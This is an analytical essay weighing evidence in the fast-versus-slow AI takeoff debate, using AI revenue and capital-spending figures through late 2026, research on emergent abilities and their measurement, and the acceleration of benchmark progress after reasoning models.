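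Christiano answered that any view about takeoff speed has to include a view about weaker AI. If systems short of AGI transform the world before AGI arrives, then takeoff was slow, and AGI probably isn't what safety researchers should focus on. So anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect the impact of those weaker systems to stay below some level, perhaps $10 trillion a year, and growth toward that level must at some point count as evidence against a fast takeoff. Christiano allowed that only the growth from $1 trillion to $10 trillion might count, if that was the part Byrnes had considered unlikely.

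Byrnes conceded that he expected language models to fall short of anything like the industrial revolution, but he thought they might become about as important as the internet or the printing press and then plateau. He considered that a huge effect by everyday standards, but one that would hardly change how people should prepare for AGI. Christiano said this was fine, but asked where the plateau was. He asked whether Byrnes would learn nothing from seeing language models at $10 billion or $100 billion, and what principle made an impact of $1 trillion possible but $10 trillion impossible.

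Byrnes didn't give a figure, but he made the good point that annual revenue of $1 billion from AI short of AGI should change nobody's mind. Human translation was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists had been using bad machine translation since the 1990s, so it would have been very unreasonable to predict that such AI would never earn that much. In his view, Christiano's theory made one obvious prediction (over $1 billion) and one controversial prediction (over $100 trillion), and was getting credit for the obvious one. He conceded that he was guessing about what people had found obvious in the past.

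Byrnes also suspected that Christiano was really reacting to the impressive things language models could do, and that the revenue was a side issue. He agreed that anyone surprised by those abilities had to change their mind. But once they had, he didn't see what more they would learn from revenue of $1 billion a year, which was tiny compared with an IT industry of more than $1 trillion. If anything, he was surprised that the revenue was so low.

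Christiano replied that people couldn't have known in advance that training a network to imitate human text would make it good enough to handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. He used revenue as a rough indicator of how general and useful the systems were. If they kept getting more useful every year, he would grow more sceptical of any fundamental divide between language models and real intelligence, even if people could always say afterwards that each new ability wasn't real thinking.

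### How much evidence is left

The tritium analogy holds only for small revenues. Conservation of energy is compatible with any half-life, but fast takeoff isn't compatible with language models earning $50 trillion a year, as Byrnes more or less granted. Christiano was justified in saying that his opponents' revenue expectations must have an upper limit, but not in assuming that they were spread evenly from $10 million upwards.

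The size of the update therefore depends on the range. Christiano was willing to raise the top to $100 trillion, because by his usual definition the question stays open until about then. That makes seven tenfold steps instead of six. At $100 billion, three of the seven remain, so the ratio falls from 3 to 7/3. Taking Byrnes's point about translation seriously means raising the bottom to $1 billion, which lowers the ratio further.

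| Range assumed under fast takeoff | Ratio at $1 billion | Ratio at $100 billion | Ratio at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| $1 billion to $100 trillion | 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

All four versions favour slow takeoff by $100 billion, though none strongly. Someone certain that any plateau would fall between $1 trillion and $10 trillion would get a ratio of exactly 1 at $100 billion, and so would have learned nothing so far. That position is coherent, but convenient to adopt after the money has come in. Byrnes said he had thought a good deal about where language models would plateau, but he gave few details.

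Another commenter defended Yudkowsky along similar lines, saying that he distinguishes a weak kind of thinking from a strong kind that scales to full generality, and that this distinction has nothing to do with money. In the commenter's view, seeing language models make money had made Yudkowsky less certain how profitable the weak kind could be, but had not changed his belief in the distinction. The commenter accepted that there had been evidence for Christiano's view, perhaps two bits, or a factor of 4. But the commenter argued that Yudkowsky could update by that much and still consider fast takeoff the most likely outcome, so he shouldn't be scolded for looking unmoved.

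Christiano thought a factor of 2 was about as much evidence as one normally gets for one realistic view of a messy subject over another. Ten such factors would turn 99.9% confidence into an even chance, so in his view people shouldn't routinely dismiss one or two of them. He accepted that people could still find fast takeoff more plausible, but he wanted them to state that view in a form that evidence could count against, and to say so when it did. That seems reasonable, although the factor of 4 in this part of the exchange came from his estimate for a different question, whether scaling up deep learning would transform the world at all, on which he had gone from 25% to 50%. Someone could be convinced that it would and still expect the transformation to be sudden.

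Byrnes thought the strong kind of thinking would involve inventing new concepts, noticing and resolving contradictions in one's own beliefs, and continuing to do so in a loop without going astray. He expected language models to be poor at this and to end up mainly assisting smart humans. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026, which is stronger evidence against that expectation than any revenue figure. However, Byrnes had also predicted more capable systems that would combine language models with other components, and it isn't clear which of his two categories the AI of 2026 belongs to.

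### Where the money stood in late 2026

In 2023 Christiano expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years, possibly sooner. He thought the existing technology could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further improvement. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest developers. It was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. These figures are run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. Todd puts the combined figure at $100 billion by July 2026, whereas superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Christiano's forecast was right, though a little cautious.

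The latest figures are higher still but less dramatic. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI's first $10 billion quarter brought in almost three times the revenue of the same quarter a year earlier. But OpenAI's run rate then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put its quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's own projections.

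Adding the two run rates gives about $131 billion, a quarter more than in August. At that pace, revenue would slightly more than double in a year, after more than tripling in each of the previous two. A few months of patchy figures can't establish a slowdown. But a slowdown would count against Christiano's view, because a slow takeoff requires revenue to grow at least another hundredfold, and Byrnes predicted a plateau.

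The totals call for some caution because OpenAI and Anthropic count cloud sales differently. You and Bye explain that when customers buy access through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its own cut while Anthropic counts the full price, which makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI. Christiano had warned in 2023 that revenue was sensitive to unimportant accounting questions like this. Such differences matter less on a log scale. Even if the true total were a third lower, the likelihood ratio on Christiano's original range would fall only from about 3.2 to 2.9.

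His argument also covered all general AI systems, and the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. That gives a ratio of about 3.5 on his original range, or 1.9 on the least favourable range in the table. Revenue has therefore added roughly another factor of 2 since he first made the argument, about what he would call a normal amount of evidence.

Revenue may have grown in surges rather than smoothly. OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022. After ChatGPT came out that November, its annualized revenue reached $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold. You and Bye see a possible second surge from late 2025, when coding agents (AI that writes and edits software largely by itself) seem to have become good enough for customers to rely on. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

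This looks a bit like what Yudkowsky described in 2021, a modest improvement in technology that crosses some threshold and has a much larger effect. The effect was far too small for FOOM, and even the fastest stretch took months. But Christiano had guessed in 2021 that the value of machine translation would grow closer to 2 times a year than 10 times, with most of the total growth coming in years of less than threefold growth. The value of language models as a whole has not grown so gradually. You and Bye suggest thinking of the curve as a stack of S-curves, which leaves the question of how many more thresholds lie ahead and how big they are.

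### Spending ran ahead of revenue

Christiano suggested in 2023 that cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, especially if large technology companies reinvest most of what AI produces. His case for a gradual takeoff looks stronger by that measure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. That is nearly three times the figure from two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Most of the increase presumably pays for general AI systems, though not all of the spending does.

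Some of the money is debt, and AI companies have also promised to spend much more. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic alone had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About half is due by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some of its contracts require payment even if it uses less capacity than it ordered.

This pattern counts against one kind of sudden takeoff. In 2021 Christiano said he would find it crazy for someone to spend $1 billion and then generate $100 billion a year, let alone to spend $100 million and take over the world. Nothing like that happened. The companies that now earn tens of billions a year from AI spent enormous sums to get there, in view of their competitors. This matches the crowded, expensive race that Hanson and Christiano pictured, not a small team working in a basement.

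Investment is weaker evidence that AI is already transforming the economy, because it reflects what investors expect AI to earn. In 2026, the four companies' capital spending was more than three times the revenue of the generative AI market. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability" (cited in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). If the expected revenue never comes, today's investment will look like a bubble, which is compatible with either view of takeoff.

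### World output has barely noticed

World output growth is still a little under 3% a year, nowhere near the 19% or so that Christiano's doubling test requires.

AI revenue is too small to change that. You and Bye estimate that the whole generative AI market is about a thousandth of the size of the world economy. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by about $100 billion during 2026, while the world economy grows by several trillion dollars a year, so even if every dollar of the increase were new output it would account for only a few percent of growth. To add the missing 16 percentage points, AI would have to contribute something like $20 trillion to $30 trillion of new output every year, which is two or three hundred times as much. (Revenue is an imperfect guide here. Customers may get far more value from AI than they pay for, or they may simply be spending money that they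 used to spend on other software.)

Exponential growth could close such a gap quickly. If frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the whole present world economy in about six years. This calculation, which You and Bye call very naive and don't offer as a forecast, does show that within about six years either the growth must slow down or AI must reshape the economy.

So far, figures for world economic growth provide little evidence for either side, because both expected growth to look normal while AI was still such a small part of the economy.

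### Gold medals without a boom

The same economic facts can also count against Christiano. The argument comes from a discussion of *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Buck liked most of the book but thought it skipped an important step. Even if superintelligence would kill everyone in a world like today's, it may arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed a great deal. To reach the title's conclusion, the book would also need to claim either that the world won't have changed much by then or that the changes won't help. Buck pictured superintelligence arriving in a world that already had much more powerful AI than today's, and where researchers were much more used to seeing their AIs do unintended things with noticeably bad results.

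A commenter answered that both claims looked more plausible in 2025 than they had four years earlier. Investment and share prices were rising very fast, but mostly on speculation, since revenue was nowhere near the trillions. AI had noticeably sped up programming and other office work, but it wasn't clear that it had sped up AI research much. Models were beating harder and harder tests before anyone had deployed them widely enough to have large economic effects. Most people in 2021 would have been surprised to hear that by 2025 anyone could use an AI that performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the economy had changed little. The commenter thought this should surprise Christiano more than it surprised Yudkowsky and Soares.

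The 2021 exchange gives this some support. Near the end of the discussion about mathematics, Yudkowsky summarized the signs they had found so far. Huge increases in GDP would suggest that Christiano was right, while an early IMO success would suggest that Yudkowsky was. By 2025, AI had achieved the IMO success without the huge increases in GDP.

But Christiano had replied at the time that an IMO gold medal "could be well before massive economic impact". He only doubted that it would come so soon. Proving theorems was never going to employ many people or make much money, so he had not predicted that a boom would follow a gold medal. The lack of a boom should surprise him much less than the date of the medal. The commenter has a stronger point about the general pattern of AI improving faster than people put it to use, because Christiano's argument for slow takeoff assumes that a somewhat weaker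 AI will have time to show its effects before a stronger one replaces it.

Christiano had described this possibility to Byrnes. He said the most realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without making predictions about existing systems was to think that AGI was coming very soon and that the impact of weaker AI couldn't grow fast enough to become large first. Another participant read Yudkowsky in the same way, as saying that weaker AI might be able to transform the world but not have time to do so before AGI arrived. On this reading, $200 billion of revenue is weak evidence by itself. Revenue would also have to be growing fast enough relative to AI's ability, and no one in the exchange proposed a way to measure that.

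The revenue figures have moved in Christiano's favour since the commenter wrote. The two leading companies' combined revenue run rate has more than quadrupled since the end of 2025. But revenue is still not in the trillions, and investment still far exceeds it. The commenter's description of the economy was out of date within a year, but the gap between AI's capabilities and its effect on world output remains.

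### Yudkowsky's markers for Christiano's world

In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Yudkowsky also named three economic events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than under his own: average programmers of roughly Mike Blume's level earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model.

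Programmers' pay has not risen to $10 million. At that rate, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would pay for about 13,000 programmers. Christiano never expected such a rise. He replied that he didn't know what kind of programmer Mike Blume was but didn't think many would ever earn that much. Its absence should therefore count as almost no evidence against his view.

A $10 trillion training run is also out of reach. It would take about 14 years of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at the 2026 rate, and Fitzgerald puts the four companies' total capital spending to date at just over $2 trillion. Christiano didn't expect such a run until after humanity had faced the main risk from misaligned AI, and he assumed Yudkowsky also thought society would eventually spend that much. He also made a weaker claim, that he probably gave $1 billion training runs a much higher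 probability than Yudkowsky did. That would have been a more useful bet. Anthropic alone has about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months from September 2026, so a $1 billion run would now be a small part of one company's computing bill. But Christiano can't get much credit for the claim, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability to compare with his.

Christiano accepted the doubling of the world economy as a fair test and was happy to bet on it, but the bet was difficult to settle. He proposed that Yudkowsky should win once it became clear that there was no longer time for four years of rapid growth, for example if output grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before. He admitted that even on those terms it would be very hard for Yudkowsky to win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

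## Emergent abilities: real jumps or an effect of measurement

Revenue measures what customers will pay for, which is only loosely tied to what AI can do. Testing AI models of increasing size is a more direct way to look for jumps. In 2022, researchers mostly at Google reported that language models had many emergent abilities, which are near zero in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. This resembled the discontinuity view. A year later, three Stanford researchers argued that most of the jumps came from how people had scored the models.

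### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In practice, this meant that scores stayed close to chance until models reached some scale, then rose well above chance. They mostly measured scale in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

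"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" drew its main examples from eight tasks across five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. GPT-3 could hardly do simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until it had 13 billion weights and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs of training. LaMDA needed about five times as much training compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better.

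People could misread a flat curve as a flaw in a model's basic design. Even the largest GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the design and suggested trying a different one. PaLM later passed the test with about eight times the compute and without that change in design.

Wei and colleagues also hand-sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, and found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Model size wasn't the only factor. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat random guessing where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not, perhaps because its training data was better.

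The word "abruptly" may be too strong, because the models were far apart in training compute. The two largest Gopher models differed about 43-fold, and the two largest Chinchilla models about 66-fold. Steady improvement across such a gap would look like a jump on the graph.

### How a smooth loss produces an abrupt score

Scores can change abruptly even while loss falls smoothly. One reason is that many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer.

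Suppose an answer is ten tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the model must get every one right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
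| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 11 percentage points to the final score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.95, half as large an increase, adds 49. At 0.50, the model succeeds about once in a thousand tries, so a test with 100 questions would probably record a score of zero.

The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so the chance of getting a ten-token answer entirely right is e^(−10 × loss). Suppose a model starts with p = 0.50 on each token, and every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss. Its chance of getting the whole answer right would then rise from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. That rise is fairly gradual, since it is spread over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but a developer who skipped the middle model would see a jump from 3% to 42%.

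A smooth loss can also result from many sudden changes. The overall loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill affects only a tiny part of it. If a model learns thousands of skills suddenly but at different times, the average can still fall smoothly. The changes inside the model are then abrupt, but the loss is too coarse to show them.

### What happened when the metric changed

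In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the reported jumps came from how answers were scored. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance would predict.

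"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-Bench results because most of the other models couldn't be queried. In a hand-sorted list, emergent abilities appeared under only 4 of 39 preferred metrics. Two of these, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities. That share is weaker evidence than it seems without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics.

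At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible jumps under a formula that divides a model family's total gain by its typical gain from one size to the next. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under an all-or-nothing metric but climbs steadily under a finer one.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. The error of a network that compresses and rebuilds images fell smoothly as the network grew. But when the network was scored by how many images it rebuilt with an error below a set threshold, an "ability" suddenly appeared. This shows that a metric can produce a jump, but not that metrics produced the jumps in language models.

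Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks even while scores stayed flat. They also tried metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained. But this was a weak defence, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that small changes in the error rate per token also cause sharp changes in those metrics.

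The multiple-choice tasks are harder for the critics to explain. Schaeffer and his colleagues made LaMDA's jumps on these tasks disappear by switching to the Brier score. This score takes the difference between the probability a model gave each option and the correct value (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), squares the differences and adds them up, so lower is better. However, a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer.

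Wei and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in three of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks. Larger models made less extreme predictions, so their loss fell on right and wrong options alike. The losses on right and wrong options diverged only at a certain size, which was also where scores rose. Part of the smooth improvement in loss may therefore reflect models becoming less overconfident rather than more knowledgeable.

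### Jumps that survive a smooth metric

Several groups have since looked for jumps that a change of metric can't remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same training loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. Performance on eight tasks improved from the start, but on the other four it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Two of those four were multiple-choice exams, and on these the threshold also appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer.

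The four tasks were two broad exams and one set of maths problems in two languages. They were hardly independent, so improvement on all four at the same threshold doesn't show that four abilities arrived at once, which would have supported the discontinuity view. Scores also climbed gradually after the threshold, although the start of a gradual climb is as hard to predict from the flat part of the curve as a sudden jump.

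Transformers also cannot solve some tasks without a minimum number of layers, the successive stages in which they process text. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes one such task, a retrieval problem. The problem is artificial, so this mainly shows that real thresholds are possible.

Developers usually train only one large model per size because each run is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

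As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed quite suddenly from failure to success. Anyone who trained one model at each size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a jump, depending on luck. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

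They found a similar split on MMLU after partly resetting and retraining a small language model 80 times. This result is less striking because one group scored near 0% and the other scored at or slightly above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The higher-scoring models had mostly learned to answer in the right format.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten individual training runs at each of five model sizes. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed tiny, then shot up between one saved version of the model and the next. This jump happened at a different point in each run, but earlier on average in larger models. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes.

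The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which control what earlier tokens it draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the new ability. This is good evidence that something abrupt happened inside the model, because no choice of metric could have produced this result. But the largest of these models was more than 400 times smaller than GPT-3, and the skills were very narrow. Nobody has run this experiment on a frontier model.

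### What each side made of the findings

Gradualists used the critique to argue that AI would not surprise anyone. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* suggested that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed". A newsletter from the education company deeplearning.ai, *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, cited the critique to support the view that people would notice dangerous AI well in advance. Both went further than the critique, which explicitly allowed that language models might have real emergent abilities.

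Their opponents thought the smooth metrics were irrelevant. In a LessWrong discussion, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, one commenter quoted an older complaint that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity, a measure calculated from loss. This is essentially Yudkowsky's 2021 argument that smooth improvement in loss doesn't imply smooth growth in impact.

Many real tasks do reward only complete success. If someone asks for 250 + 130 and the model answers 980, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is useless. Niroula, a blogger who discusses Wei's arithmetic example, thinks most interesting problems are like this. A program or cyberattack that needs ten steps to work will behave like the ten-token answer in the table.

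That is a good objection to the claim that nothing sudden happens, but it doesn't apply to all paid work. A translation with two clumsy sentences is still useful, and a programmer can fix a mostly correct draft. Other tasks are only useful when the whole result is correct, and nobody in this exchange estimated how much of the economy each kind makes up.

Even if every jump on the 2022 list were real, the list would be weak evidence against a gradual takeoff, because Christiano's prediction is about AI's total effect on the world. If a thousand abilities arrive suddenly but at different times, their total value can still grow smoothly, just as the loss falls smoothly. A jump would matter for takeoff if many abilities arrived together, or if a single one, such as doing AI research without human help, accounted for most of the impact. Unscrambling words and adding three-digit numbers have too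 little impact for that.

### Smooth in hindsight, predictable in advance

The two sides often talked past each other because progress can be smooth without being predictable. As Yudkowsky had warned, someone can usually find a smooth curve after the fact. To get any warning, people need to predict the metric they care about before the larger model exists. Wei's first reply to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* was that scores from smaller models don't make emergence easy to predict.

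Schaeffer's later work supports him to a surprising degree. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice tests in five model families. On their main example benchmark, the raw log-probability of the correct answer closely tracked training compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when they considered only the listed options, because a model can raise the probability of the right answer while raising that of a wrong one even more. The Brier score, which had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in 2023, did nothing to restore predictability.

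Irregular curves were also common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, were very noisy or jumped suddenly. One common-sense test showed a clean trend in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's, even though both groups had trained on some of the same data. Because some of the 28 tasks were merely noisy, the result is stronger evidence that forecasts are unreliable than that abilities jump.

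Forecasting methods have been improving, however. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would learn it without that training. The predictions worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute. That is useful, but the largest version of GPT-3 used almost 14 times as much compute as the second largest. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) trained a neural network to predict scores on 66 tasks, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. A low average can still hide a large error on the rare task where scores jump suddenly.

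The strongest result for the gradualists came in November 2026. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) dealt with the flat part of the curve, where weak models score zero, by giving models hints, such as part of a worked solution or some influence from a stronger model over each token. With enough help, even weak models scored above zero, and their scores rose smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers fitted one curve to both model size and amount of help, then used it to predict how a larger model would score without help.

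A model trained with about 10²³ FLOPs scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A forecast based only on models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute was within 3 percentage points, while the standard method was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the new method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. It forecast the ordinary all-or-nothing score, so it avoids the objection that smooth metrics measure the wrong thing. The results show that small models were making measurable progress even when they seemed unable to do the tasks.

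The forecasts were for models that existed at the time, though van Adrichem and colleagues kept those models' scores out of the fit. The method also requires an existing test and either worked solutions or a stronger model that can already do the task. A safety team could probably meet these requirements for a dangerous ability that people already know to look for. But Wei noted in replying to the critics that nobody has tested every possible task. Hints don't help with an ability that nobody has thought to test.

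## Reasoning models and the size of the jumps

The emergent abilities of 2022 appeared as developers trained larger models on more text. In late 2024 developers began to rely on a second way of improving language models, and several measures of AI ability have since risen about twice as fast. Deciding which side this favours requires a way to measure the size of a jump.

### What changed in late 2024

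A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers start with an ordinary language model and give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model attempts each problem many times. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, so nobody has to write a correct solution for the model to copy.

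Developers also began to use more computation on each answer. An ordinary model starts its answer straight away, while a reasoning model may first write thousands of words of working, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to use this extra computation well, so each change makes the other more effective.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The full o1 followed in December and o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-4o scored 129 in August 2024. Then o1-preview scored 136, o1 143 and o3 147. OpenAI's main models gained 3 points in the first seventeen months and 18 in the next eight.

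### How to measure a jump in years

A gain of 18 points means little to someone who doesn't know the index. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump in years ahead of trend, meaning how much longer the earlier trend would have taken to reach the new level. This unit works for any technology.

The size of a jump, in years, is the gain since the last data point divided by the earlier yearly rate of progress, minus the years that passed. For example, if a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new machine that reaches 800 has gained 200, or 100 years' worth of progress, in 5 years, which puts it 95 years ahead of trend.

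AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. Its researchers chose 38 trends that looked likely to contain jumps and found that ten events had caused large, robust ones. The first nuclear weapons, which Christiano had named as the biggest exception to gradual progress, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight.

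Two of the cases came from AI, and neither showed a jump as large as ten years of progress. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, did not reduce image recognition errors by that much, although the comparison rests on only two years of earlier competition results. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no such jump between 1984 and 2018.

The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve one fits to the earlier data. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships of the time had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

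### Level and slope

A new technology can raise a trend in two ways. It can lift the level once, after which progress continues at the old rate and stays a fixed number of years ahead of the old trend, or it can steepen the slope, so that the lead grows every year.

Suppose the old trend rises by b points a year. A new technology adds L points at once and raises the rate to c points a year. After T years, progress is this far ahead of the old trend:

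years ahead = L/b + (c/b − 1) × T

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that some famous jumps were mostly changes in the rate of progress. In the 1980s, physicists discovered a new family of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. One of them worked at a temperature 140 years ahead of the trend. But the whole family also raised the rate of progress from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvins a year, which Grace thought was the more basic change.

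Reasoning models seem to have brought some of both. In data up to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the ECI, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. Extending the older trend shows how far above it each new model was.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Non-reasoning trend at that date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
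| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.6 | 0.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 1.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 140.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 2.9 |

The fitted line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above the old line in September 2024, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 it was about 2.8 years ahead. The steeper slope contributed roughly two years of that lead, and the initial jump contributed less than one. No record-setting reasoning model was ever more than about six weeks ahead of the reasoning-model line.

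The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, were not clear outliers. Both scored within the range expected for the next record in September 2024, about 127 to 138, given how much earlier scores had varied around the old trend. The full o1, three months later, was the first to score clearly above the expected range.

### Did reasoning models cause the speed-up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more formally in April. The researchers used four measures of ability: the ECI, METR's time horizon (explained in the next part), an index of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. They tried eight kinds of curve on each, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that steepen smoothly. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions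 for the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test.

Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. The pair of separate lines fit those three best, with a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. A single straight line fit the fourth, WeirdML, best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training for such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

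The three measures on which progress sped up mostly concern programming and maths, where computers can check answers. This is what one would expect if reinforcement learning on checkable problems caused the change. So progress may not have sped up nearly as much on work that is hard to check.

Some of the smoothly steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. The data therefore show that progress got faster, but it is much less clear whether it sped up abruptly in September 2024 or had already been accelerating for a while.

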